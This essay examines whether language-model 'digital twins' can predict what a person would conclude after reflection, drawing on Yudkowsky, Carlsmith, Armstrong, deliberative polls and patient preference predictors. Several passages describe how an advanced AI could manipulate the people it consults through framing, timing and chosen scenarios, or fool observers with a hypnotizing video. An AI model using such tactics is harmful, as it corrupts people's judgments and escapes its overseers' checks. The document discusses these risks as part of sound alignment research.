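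Thinking for longer doesn't always widen the spread. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, someone can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City, but would predictably move to Australia if he were a nicer person. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the most hopeful case to a landscape with a beacon on its highest peak, which travelers notice from the top of whichever smaller hill they have climbed, but it doesn't treat this case as likely enough to bet the future on.

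A bag of colored balls shows how a person's view could settle even if nothing fixed in advance where it would settle. The bag starts with one red ball and one blue. Each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same color. Red stands for Ana thinking of copying as having a baby, and blue for thinking of it as having an operation. The added balls represent the assumption that the more often she has used a comparison, the more readily the next argument reminds her of it. After a few hundred draws, the share of red balls hardly changes. But a new bag started the same way settles at a different share, and mathematicians can prove that every final share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Ana could end at 90 percent red or at 20 percent, and either way she would feel that she had thought the matter through.

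Nobody knows whether human reflection works like this. A researcher could look for signs of it by running the simulation many times with the same arguments in different orders. If the twin's conclusions vary, a single run can't establish what Ana would conclude. If they agree, the cause could be Ana's values or a hidden anchor in the model.

### Who does the explaining

Someone has to choose what the simulated Ana hears. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes an AI that wants to ask a human whether some way of influencing people counts as manipulation. The AI can tell that the human will answer A if it presents the question in manner X, and B if it presents it in manner Y. Asking is then no longer a neutral way to find out, because choosing between X and Y itself influences the human.

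An AI with something to gain could exploit this. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) lists ways an advanced agent with a good model of people could get the answers it wanted. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, or use words that meant something slightly different to them. It could also choose its hypothetical scenarios. People react differently to diverting a train so that it kills one person than to pushing somebody in front of it, so the agent could ask about whichever case suited it and generalize from the answer.

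The difficulty remains even when the teacher is honest, because anyone who explains copying to Ana has to decide whether to begin with a grieving family or an electricity bill. In a simulation, the same language model may play both teacher and pupil, in which case the pupil will share any slant in the teacher's explanations.

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* lets people consider more arguments as long as the arguments aren't "hacking" their brains. It gives the example of a rotating spiral of pixels that changes your mind just by acting on your visual system. The spiral is easy to rule out, but Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, describes a harder case. A novel contains no falsehoods or bad logic but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would do the same to her has to decide whether her ideal reflection includes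 reading it. She can't settle this by asking whether she would be glad to have read it, because the novel itself would make her glad.

Carlsmith suggests being wary of persuasion that would have worked regardless of its content. A researcher could turn this into a test by having the same simulated teacher argue for a limit on copies in one run and against it in another. If the twin agrees both times, its conclusion comes from the teacher. A real person might fail this test too, and Carlsmith points out that ordinary attachments also depend little on their content. Most of us, for example, would have loved a different home town if we had grown up there.

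### Thinking the way a person thinks

Carlsmith's newer essay describes much of philosophy as extending our concepts to cases we haven't met. Philosophers propose a principle, look at what it implies for odd cases, and revise either the principle or their intuitions until the two agree. He isn't sure that there is one correct way to do this. For example, people who ask whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments may be able to extend their existing morals in several ways that give different answers. They may still want the question handled in their own way, even if they can't say what that way is.

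That is why he calls the aim "human-like" rather than "correct" philosophy. If the right method depends on accidents of human psychology, teaching it to an AI would be more like raising someone in a particular culture than like teaching mathematics.

Carlsmith divides the problem into capability and disposition. He expects advanced AIs to become capable of human-like philosophy eventually, since a superintelligence would know how humans extend their ethics. He worries more about whether it would be disposed to reason that way rather than in some other way. This disposition is hard to train because there is so little feedback. Ethics has no equivalent of the election result that shows whether a forecast was right.

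The same division applies to simulating Ana. A model might be able to predict that she decides hard cases by picturing a patient she once nursed, yet still simulate her drawing up a list of principles because its training favored such answers. Peng and colleagues' twins avoided many common errors of judgment, which suggests that this risk is real. Over a hundred steps, reasoning that is a little too tidy could lead to a very consistent position that Ana would never hold.

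Human-like reasoning might not be enough either. Carlsmith allows that different people would extend their values differently even on reflection, so the model would need to reason like Ana in particular. He thinks an AI with a slightly inhuman concept of honesty could still be honest in the cases that matter, but he expects a close match to be more important in edge cases, where small differences between concepts lead to different answers. A thousand people with the same past are an edge case for almost every concept Ana would use.

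### Discovering a view or creating one

Philosophers have long used imagined reflection to define what is good for a person. In Peter Railton's 1986 example, a traveler called Lonnie feels ill and longs for milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so on Railton's view drinking them is what is good for him. Arbital names Railton and John Harsanyi, who had a similar theory, among the closest forerunners of extrapolated volition. Luke Muehlhauser recommended such theories as a promising basis for machine ethics.

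In Arbital's version, reflection reveals an answer that already exists. The page compares this to counting apples on a table. You can miscount them, and a pill that changes your count doesn't change how many there are. Likewise, Ana could be wrong about what she would value on reflection, and brainwashing her wouldn't change the right answer.

Carlsmith disagrees. Human values are tangled, and reflection is supposed to make them coherent, so there is no separate record of the values to check the result against. There would be one if people were like an imaginary robot with "maximize paperclips" written in a slot in its head, because we could make the robot cleverer and check that the slot hadn't changed. Someone also has to choose the kind of reflection, and Ana may have no opinion about how long she should think or who she should spend time with while she does. Asking what an ideally reflective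 Ana would choose is circular, because the answer depends on the kind of reflection.

Joe Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. This "galaxy Joe" can't explain why, and says only that it is a bit like happiness. The ordinary Joe would rather have happy puppies. The thought experiment assumes he would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe, but he still has to decide whether to trust that process. Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values by making such choices, and that they are free to reject what an idealized self would want.

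Lonnie's case looks like discovery because he already wants to feel better and only needs to learn the facts about milk. Some of Ana's reflection would be similar. If she thinks of a copy as a phone backup, learning that it can feel lonely corrects a mistake. But she could know every fact about copying and still have to choose whether making a copy is more like having a baby or having an operation. Still, Carlsmith expects his possible selves to agree on some things, since few of them would devote their lives to eating bricks. Ana's possible selves would presumably agree about torment.

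A forecaster can work with either view. There is a definite answer, or at least definite odds, for what Ana would say after a year with certain books and companions, and a good enough model could get it right. But if Carlsmith is right, it would be misleading to report the result as what Ana really thinks. It would be what she would come to think after that year, and she might disagree if she heard it now.

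### Explaining the question to the living person

Researchers could educate Ana rather than simulate her education. Deliberative polls do this with groups. Organizers survey a random sample of people and give them balanced briefing material. The participants discuss it in small groups and question experts from both sides, and then the organizers survey them again.

In 2017, the South Korean government used this method to decide whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. At the start, about 37 percent of the public wanted to finish them, 28 percent wanted to stop and 36 percent were undecided. After about a month of study and a final weekend together, the 471 participants had to choose, and nearly 60 percent chose to finish the reactors. Many people who began without a view evidently acquired one. But reactors are familiar, and the participants had heard the arguments for years.

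Researchers have recently tried conversations with a language model as a cheaper form of explanation. *DeliberationBench* (2026) used 65 policy questions to compare the effects of 4,088 such conversations with the results of earlier deliberative polls. People's answers changed by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10 for questions from the poll America in One Room, and by 1.30 points for questions from Meta's Community Forum.

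Those averages probably include some noise. In the earlier invented example, Ana's answers to the same wording had a variance of 0.5, so two of them would differ by about 0.8 points on average even if nothing had happened in between. But the study attributes the changes in attitudes to discussing the issue, not to just thinking about it or to chatting with a language model about something else. The average changes also tended to go in the same direction as those in the earlier polls, including within political parties. So talking to a language model for a while may change people's attitudes roughly as a weekend of group discussion does, at least on average and on ordinary policy.

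There is less evidence that such changes last. America in One Room brought more than 500 American voters together in 2019. James Fishkin, who invented deliberative polling, and his colleagues found that about a year later the participants' voting intentions and actual votes still differed from those of a control group. They attribute this mainly to the participants' greater interest in politics, so it doesn't show that they kept each new opinion. If Ana ends Sunday evening supporting a limit on copies, researchers would have to call her again a few months later to learn whether she still does.

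Explaining the question to the real Ana avoids most of the errors of simulation, because every reaction is hers. The result still depends on who explains, and researchers can try only one order of arguments on her, since she can't forget the first, while they can try hundreds in a simulation. Simulations may be most useful for finding out beforehand which orders and wordings seem to matter, so that researchers can give real participants a fairer explanation.

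### Comparing simulated and real changes of mind

Two experiments from 2026 compared simulated changes of mind with real ones. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, people rated their stance on a topic, read three comments by others, and then rated their stance again and said how convincing each comment was. A language model simulated each participant, using the same comments and a profile of that person. The simulations reproduced people's belief updates poorly. The participants' own stances shifted only slightly, towards more balanced positions on average, so the experiment involved very little reflection.

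*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) simulated a longer process. The researchers created simulated citizens from the first survey answers of real respondents in the Shin-Kori poll, took them through the same surveys and deliberation, and compared them with the real panel at each stage. The paper concludes that a simulation can meet some of these three conditions without meeting the others: it looks like a deliberation, its opinions match the public's, and its simulated citizens change their minds because of what they tell each other. A simulated town meeting could therefore have a lively debate and end close to the real vote, even though its members would have moved in the same direction without the debate.

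Nobody seems to have simulated days of reflection by a particular person and then checked the conclusion against what that person came to think. To show that it can simulate reflection, a model would have to predict who changes their answer, in which direction, and who changes only when the explanation starts with a particular point. A high correlation with people's final answers isn't enough, because their first answers may already predict the final ones well. Suppose people's first answers about copying have a variance of 6, and an afternoon of explanation then moves each person by an amount unrelated to their first answer, with a variance of 1. A model that knows the first answers and predicts no change will have a correlation of √(6/7), or about 0.93, with the final answers.

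## Deciding how far to rely on the answer

Suppose a clinic learns to copy people before anyone has checked whether a simulated Ana reaches the conclusions the real Ana would. Its directors have a prediction that she would allow a thousand copies of herself and must decide whether to act on it. Yudkowsky proposed rules for this kind of decision in 2004, as part of his plan for an AI that follows people's extrapolated wishes.

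### Spread, muddle and distance

His rules use three quantities, which he called ad hoc and expected to replace. One is spread, meaning unpredictability, as in Fred's many possible futures. Ana's wish has high spread if she would favor a limit on copies after some plausible lines of reflection and oppose it after others.

Muddle measures self-contradiction. Yudkowsky's example is someone who wouldn't want a banana if he got one, but would complain indignantly if he didn't. Ana would be muddled about copying if she were outraged both when a committee refused somebody a copy and when a copy turned up with nobody to look after it, so that no policy would satisfy her.

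Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the wish to Ana as she is now, and how shaky the steps that led to it were. At short distance, she would readily agree once it was explained. At medium distance, she would need a long education before the conclusion seemed obvious in hindsight. At long distance, she would find it incomprehensible, which Yudkowsky distinguishes from finding it outrageous or annoying.

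Ana's objection to tormenting copies scores low on all three. But a wish can have little spread and still be very distant. For example, perhaps nearly every version of Ana who reflected for centuries would decide that minds aren't things one can count. That prediction would be reliable, but Ana as she is today wouldn't understand it.

These quantities describe the person, as an AI with a complete readout of her brain might measure them. A language model adds its own errors, so even if Ana's digital twin gives the same answer every time, her spread may be large.

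Yudkowsky sets much stricter limits on people than on AIs. He thinks a person helping a friend shouldn't extrapolate the friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because we are bad at it and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept that. By this standard, the clinic's directors could act on what Ana would accept after a short explanation, but not on what she might come to think in ten years.

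### A predicted no and a predicted yes

Yudkowsky wanted an AI that looks further ahead to discount a predicted "yes" faster than a predicted "no" as distance, muddle and spread increase. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will attach a huge value to cheesecake, for no reason we can understand. He thinks this may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably justifies stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

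His reason is that preventing one narrow outcome leaves most possible futures open, while steering towards one closes most of them. So if a model predicts that Ana would eventually regret the thousand copies, for reasons she can't yet understand, the clinic has some reason to hold off. A similar prediction that she would eventually be delighted is a poor reason to make them.

However, whether an answer counts as a yes or a no can depend on the question, since "no" to making copies is "yes" to a ban on them. It seems better to ask which mistake the clinic could undo. If it refuses this year, it can usually agree next year, but once it has made a thousand copies, it can't take them back without killing people who may want to live.

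Letting any single objection stop a plan would also block many harmless plans. Suppose the clinic consults ten simulated Anas about a harmless plan, and each has a 10 percent chance of objecting by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, at least one Ana will object 65 percent of the time. Yudkowsky's version partly avoids this problem by giving less weight to muddled opposition and more to strong wishes.

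He also wanted a young AI not to guess when spread and muddle are too great. It should instead leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or go through a controlled shutdown. The attempt would then fail visibly and safely if human wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate. People wouldn't notice a bad guess, because a confabulated answer about copies reads just like a well-founded one. Where humanity's future depends on decisions that people haven't made yet, the AI should keep the options open and wait for them to decide.

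Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky became less sure that programmers should build in his rules about how much agreement an action needs. Such caution might make it too hard to move away from whatever the programmers had chosen at the start, even if they had chosen badly.

### How much confidence is enough

Yudkowsky didn't say how much uncertainty is too much. We can work out a threshold if we are willing to put numbers on the costs. Suppose that acting on a wrong prediction costs 100, acting on a right one costs nothing, and waiting costs 5 but reveals the right answer. If p is the probability that the prediction is right, then the expected cost of acting is

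100 × (1 − p)

The clinic should act only if it is more than 95 percent confident in the answer, because only then is the expected loss from acting less than 5, the loss from waiting. In general, the confidence threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the loss from waiting to the loss from a mistake.

When a question is unprecedented, the confidence in the predicted answer is uncertain too. Suppose the directors can say only that it lies between 60 and 97 percent. The expected cost of acting is then between 3 and 40, so acting would save 2 at best and lose 35 at worst compared with waiting. They should wait, because acting would be justified only if they were about 95 percent sure that the right figure was 97 and not 60.

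While they wait, the obvious step is to ring Ana, which takes very little effort. The call can't give them her reflective reply, but she can tell them whether she wants anyone to act on a guess about it.

If the directors are only advising others, such as a committee drafting a law, they can report a range instead of choosing. In the earlier invented example, Ana's average answer on limiting copies was 3 when the question called them backups and 8 when it called them new people. "Between 3 and 8, depending on the wording" is less convenient than "5", but it shows the committee that she has no settled answer.

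They can also look for an action that leaves the decision open. The clinic might store a scan of Ana's brain without running it, or make one copy and see how she and the copy get on. Making even one copy creates a person and can't be undone, so storing the scan is safer, provided that Ana agrees to it.

### When waiting is expensive or impossible

The 95 percent threshold applies if waiting costs 5 and settles the question. If there is still a one-in-fifty chance of a mistake after waiting, the expected cost of waiting is 5 + 2 = 7, and the threshold falls to 93 percent. If nobody will learn anything in the meantime, the directors incur the cost of 5 and face the same choice again.

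A mistake may also be easy to correct. If the clinic could fully fix any mistake at a loss of 4, it would never lose more than 4 by acting, whereas it would lose 5 by waiting. It should therefore act, however unsure it is.

Now suppose that Ana is unconscious and dying, and the clinic can copy her tonight or never. Waiting has become the same as refusing. Say that copying her against her wishes would cost 100, and that letting her die when she would have wanted a copy would cost 300. The clinic should copy her if

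300 × p > 100 × (1 − p)

which means if p is above 25 percent. The directors' whole range of 60 to 97 percent is above that, so they should act on the same evidence that told them to wait before.

But if we swap the sizes of the two harms, the threshold becomes 75 percent, which is inside the range, so the calculation no longer settles the decision. It isn't clear which harm is greater. How bad it is to create someone as a copy against the original's wishes is another unprecedented question, and we can't answer it from Ana's interview either.

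### How much depends on an edge case

Armstrong thinks mistakes about underdefined situations could be disastrous. He allows that most of his examples are fairly mild, but the danger is much greater when a huge possible good comes with a huge possible harm. In one of his examples, imperfect brain emulations might end death and most suffering but change people's personalities, perhaps subtly and to someone else's advantage. Or people might lose their memories over a year of subjective time and have only stored pictures and videos of their former lives. Armstrong thinks we would need to work out how large the gains and losses are before accepting such a trade-off. He also asks whether we would accept a 1 percent higher risk of human extinction to avoid outcomes like these.

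Carlsmith is less worried about edge cases in general. Suppose you value life and come across a self-replicating cellular automaton, a pattern on a computer grid that copies itself. There may be no answer to whether it is alive. Even if it is, whatever makes it a doubtful case probably also makes it less valuable than a dog. He adds that people often get philosophical questions wrong, including some about honesty and politics, and still get by. These errors can be harmful, but he thinks they threaten the whole future only if they lead us permanently down the wrong path.

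The point about edge cases doesn't seem to help much with Ana's question. A copy of Ana is an edge case of "another person" because the two share a past, but if copies are conscious, a copy in pain is an ordinary case of somebody in pain, and the shared past doesn't reduce that pain. The argument works better for questions such as whether Ana and her copy may use the same library card.

Carlsmith's point about correction is stronger. If one volunteer tries an imperfect emulation and keeps her original brain, people can learn from the result. But if everybody moves into emulations and destroys the originals, nobody can go back, and only people altered by the change will be left to judge it. Armstrong's example is frightening mainly because this second case is easy to imagine.

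Carlsmith makes his own exceptions, most importantly for manipulation. Advanced AIs would be better at predicting and controlling people's reactions than parents are with children or advertisers with customers. Brainwashing is obviously wrong, but it is much less clear how much emotional rhetoric such an AI may use. Carlsmith thinks systematic manipulation of people by AIs would be an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's future. People might also fail to correct it, because those who have been manipulated may not see anything wrong.

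An AI also can't always ask people, because the situation may be too complicated to explain, there may be no time, or the way it asks may determine the reply. Carlsmith wants to put off the most delicate questions, such as how to settle space, until safe AIs can help with them. He worries that this won't work for questions about manipulation, since those AIs could manipulate the researchers using them.

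### Caution as a substitute

A careful enough AI might not need to know anyone's extrapolated values. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has suggested something like this. In Armstrong's summary, the AI should act only when typical people would judge both the action and its results to be good, and do nothing if the risk of something weird is too high. Such an AI would decline a request to make a thousand Anas.

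Armstrong replied in *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?*, after discussions with his colleague Rebecca Gorman. He imagines an AI that makes a video to persuade someone to do something reasonable. The video looks normal, but its color scheme happens to hypnotize that particular viewer. An observer would see nothing wrong, because a typical action has led to a typical result. If the AI is far more capable than we are, its actions and their results may be typical only as far as a human can tell.

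One reply in the comments is that the AI could judge its whole plan by its own understanding of it, rather than by how the plan would look to a human. It would know about the hypnosis and reject the video. This seems right if researchers can get an AI to apply the human idea of acceptable behavior honestly to its own plans, but that is a large part of the problem they are trying to solve.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, proposed an AI that would ask people what to do after explaining the options and their consequences. If their answers depended on the phrasing, it would ask them how to phrase the question. Armstrong objects that even knowing when to ask requires a good grasp of human values. "Shall I move six centimeters to the right?" is usually a pointless question, but it matters a great deal if a cat is between the robot and the wall. An AI whose only goal was to get feedback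 might fill the universe with pseudo-humans that constantly provide feedback.

A good reply to this, in the discussion below the article, is that Alice can help Bob without knowing what he would value after ideal reflection, and she could probably help an alien too. She would start by learning how the alien thinks, and be very conservative until she had. Armstrong doubts she could do this with a sufficiently strange alien, because she would read human assumptions into everything it did.

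I think the cat supports Shah more than Armstrong. The robot needs to know that people care about cats, an ordinary value it can learn from ordinary cases. Similarly, an AI can recognize that it should ask about copying a nurse a thousand times, even if it has no idea what the answer should be. Armstrong agrees that an AI doesn't need to know all human values, only enough to work out the others as it needs them.

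Caution also works best while most of life is still familiar, because doing nothing stops being safe when everything is strange. In a society run by machines, an AI that switched itself off whenever it met something new might leave a hospital with no one to run it.

### Patients who can no longer be asked

Doctors already have to act on predicted wishes. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with a 26-year-old woman who suffers a severe brain injury after her heart stops. Six months later she is still in a vegetative state. She left no instructions, and her husband and her parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue.

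In many countries, whoever decides for a patient who can't decide for herself should use substituted judgment, which means choosing what she would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this into a factual question, what she would have decided, and a moral claim, that others should therefore act on that decision. Most research on digital twins concerns the factual question, and even a perfect answer to it would not establish the moral claim.

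Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, which would use a public survey about imaginary illnesses to predict a patient's choice from facts such as her age and religion. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes three roles that Rid and Wendler considered for it: an aid to discussion, a weak default that applies unless the family objects, or a strong default that applies unless there is a compelling reason to think it wrong.

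Earp and colleagues want to replace the demographic facts with the patient's own words. Under their proposal, called P4, they would fine-tune a language model on her e-mails, medical records or answers to questionnaires, and then ask it what she would want. People's written instructions, or advance directives, often don't cover the situation that arises. Earp and colleagues hope a P4 could fill the gap by inferring the structure of a patient's preferences across many situations.

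They acknowledge that nobody can be certain what an incapacitated patient would have chosen. They also warn that a language model's answers sound just as confident when they are based on little evidence, which could lead doctors and families to trust them too much. They suggest that a P4 should calculate and state its uncertainty, partly because some patients would have been unsure themselves.

Starke and Jox warned that a P4 may fall back on the view most common in its original training text. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, treat this as a technical problem. Developers can adjust how strongly the personal data affects the model, and only experiments will show how well that works. This approach is reasonable when the personal data contains relevant evidence, but otherwise giving the data more weight can only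 make the model sound more like the patient, without making its prediction more accurate.

Marchegiani (2026) presents this as a dilemma in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. She imagines that a car crash has left a woman, Alice, unconscious and permanently paralyzed. If Alice recently messaged a friend that she could think of nothing worse than life on a machine, her family can read the message themselves and see its date and context. If she never said anything relevant, a P4 may still predict that she wants to stay on life support, and her family can't tell that the prediction came from other people's writing.

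Marchegiani would rather have a program that searches a patient's messages and shows the family what she said for and against the treatment. For Ana, it would accurately represent her interview by showing her remarks about patients' rights on one side and those about parents' duties on the other, without indicating which apply to copies.

The dilemma leaves out much ordinary inference, though. Miriam, in de Font-Reaulx's example, may never have mentioned a new flu vaccine, but we can still predict that she will want it. If the program doesn't infer this from her earlier statements, her family must, and relatives are often wrong about patients' wishes too. A better system might show both the statements and the inference, so that people could see where the reasoning went beyond what the patient had said.

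In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues describe a P4 as a source of information for families and doctors, who would remain responsible for the decision. They also say it should predict what fits the patient's deeper values, not the choice she would literally have made. For example, doctors shouldn't withhold an intravenous drug just because the patient had a morbid fear of needles. This aim is appealing, but it makes the prediction harder to check, because researchers can test a P4 by giving healthy people imaginary cases, but their answers will also reflect fears like this one.

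Medical ethics also has a rule for cases where there is too little evidence to predict what a patient would want. Funer and Hempeler describe a widely accepted order in which doctors should first follow any wishes the patient has expressed. If there are none, they should follow her presumed wishes, inferred from her values and past choices. If nobody knows anything about those, they should do what is best for her, judged by what a reasonable person would want. When there is less evidence about the individual, people should be more hesitant to present the decision as hers. *Proxy consent to clinical research participation* quotes a similar principle for enrolling patients in research, that as a proxy's knowledge of someone's values approaches zero, so does the ethical validity of the decision.

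The last step helps much less with copying. Doctors have plenty of experience with what is good for people with pneumonia, but nobody knows what a reasonable person would want for a thousand copies of herself. This is another reason for the clinic to keep the options open when it can wait.

Funer and Hempeler mainly argue that people should spend at least as much effort on helping patients state their wishes in advance as on predicting them. A stated wish is better evidence than an inferred one. The patient also makes a decision by stating a wish, whereas a prediction only describes what she would probably prefer. If Ana signs a document refusing to let anyone copy her, the clinic has a reason to obey it that doesn't depend on how well it predicts what she would say next week.

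Ana may need help writing it, since most people wouldn't know where to start. The bioethicists Ballantyne and Style, cited by Earp and colleagues, suggest that a P4 could draft an advance directive for the person to correct while she still can. Given the results of Hall and colleagues' clipboard trick, Ana would be wise to write down her own answers before she sees the draft.

The document could also say whether she wants a model to speak for her at all. Some people have firm views about how others should work out their wishes. Yudkowsky allowed for such objections in 2004. He expected his whole project to stop if his AI predicted that people wouldn't want a machine to predict them.
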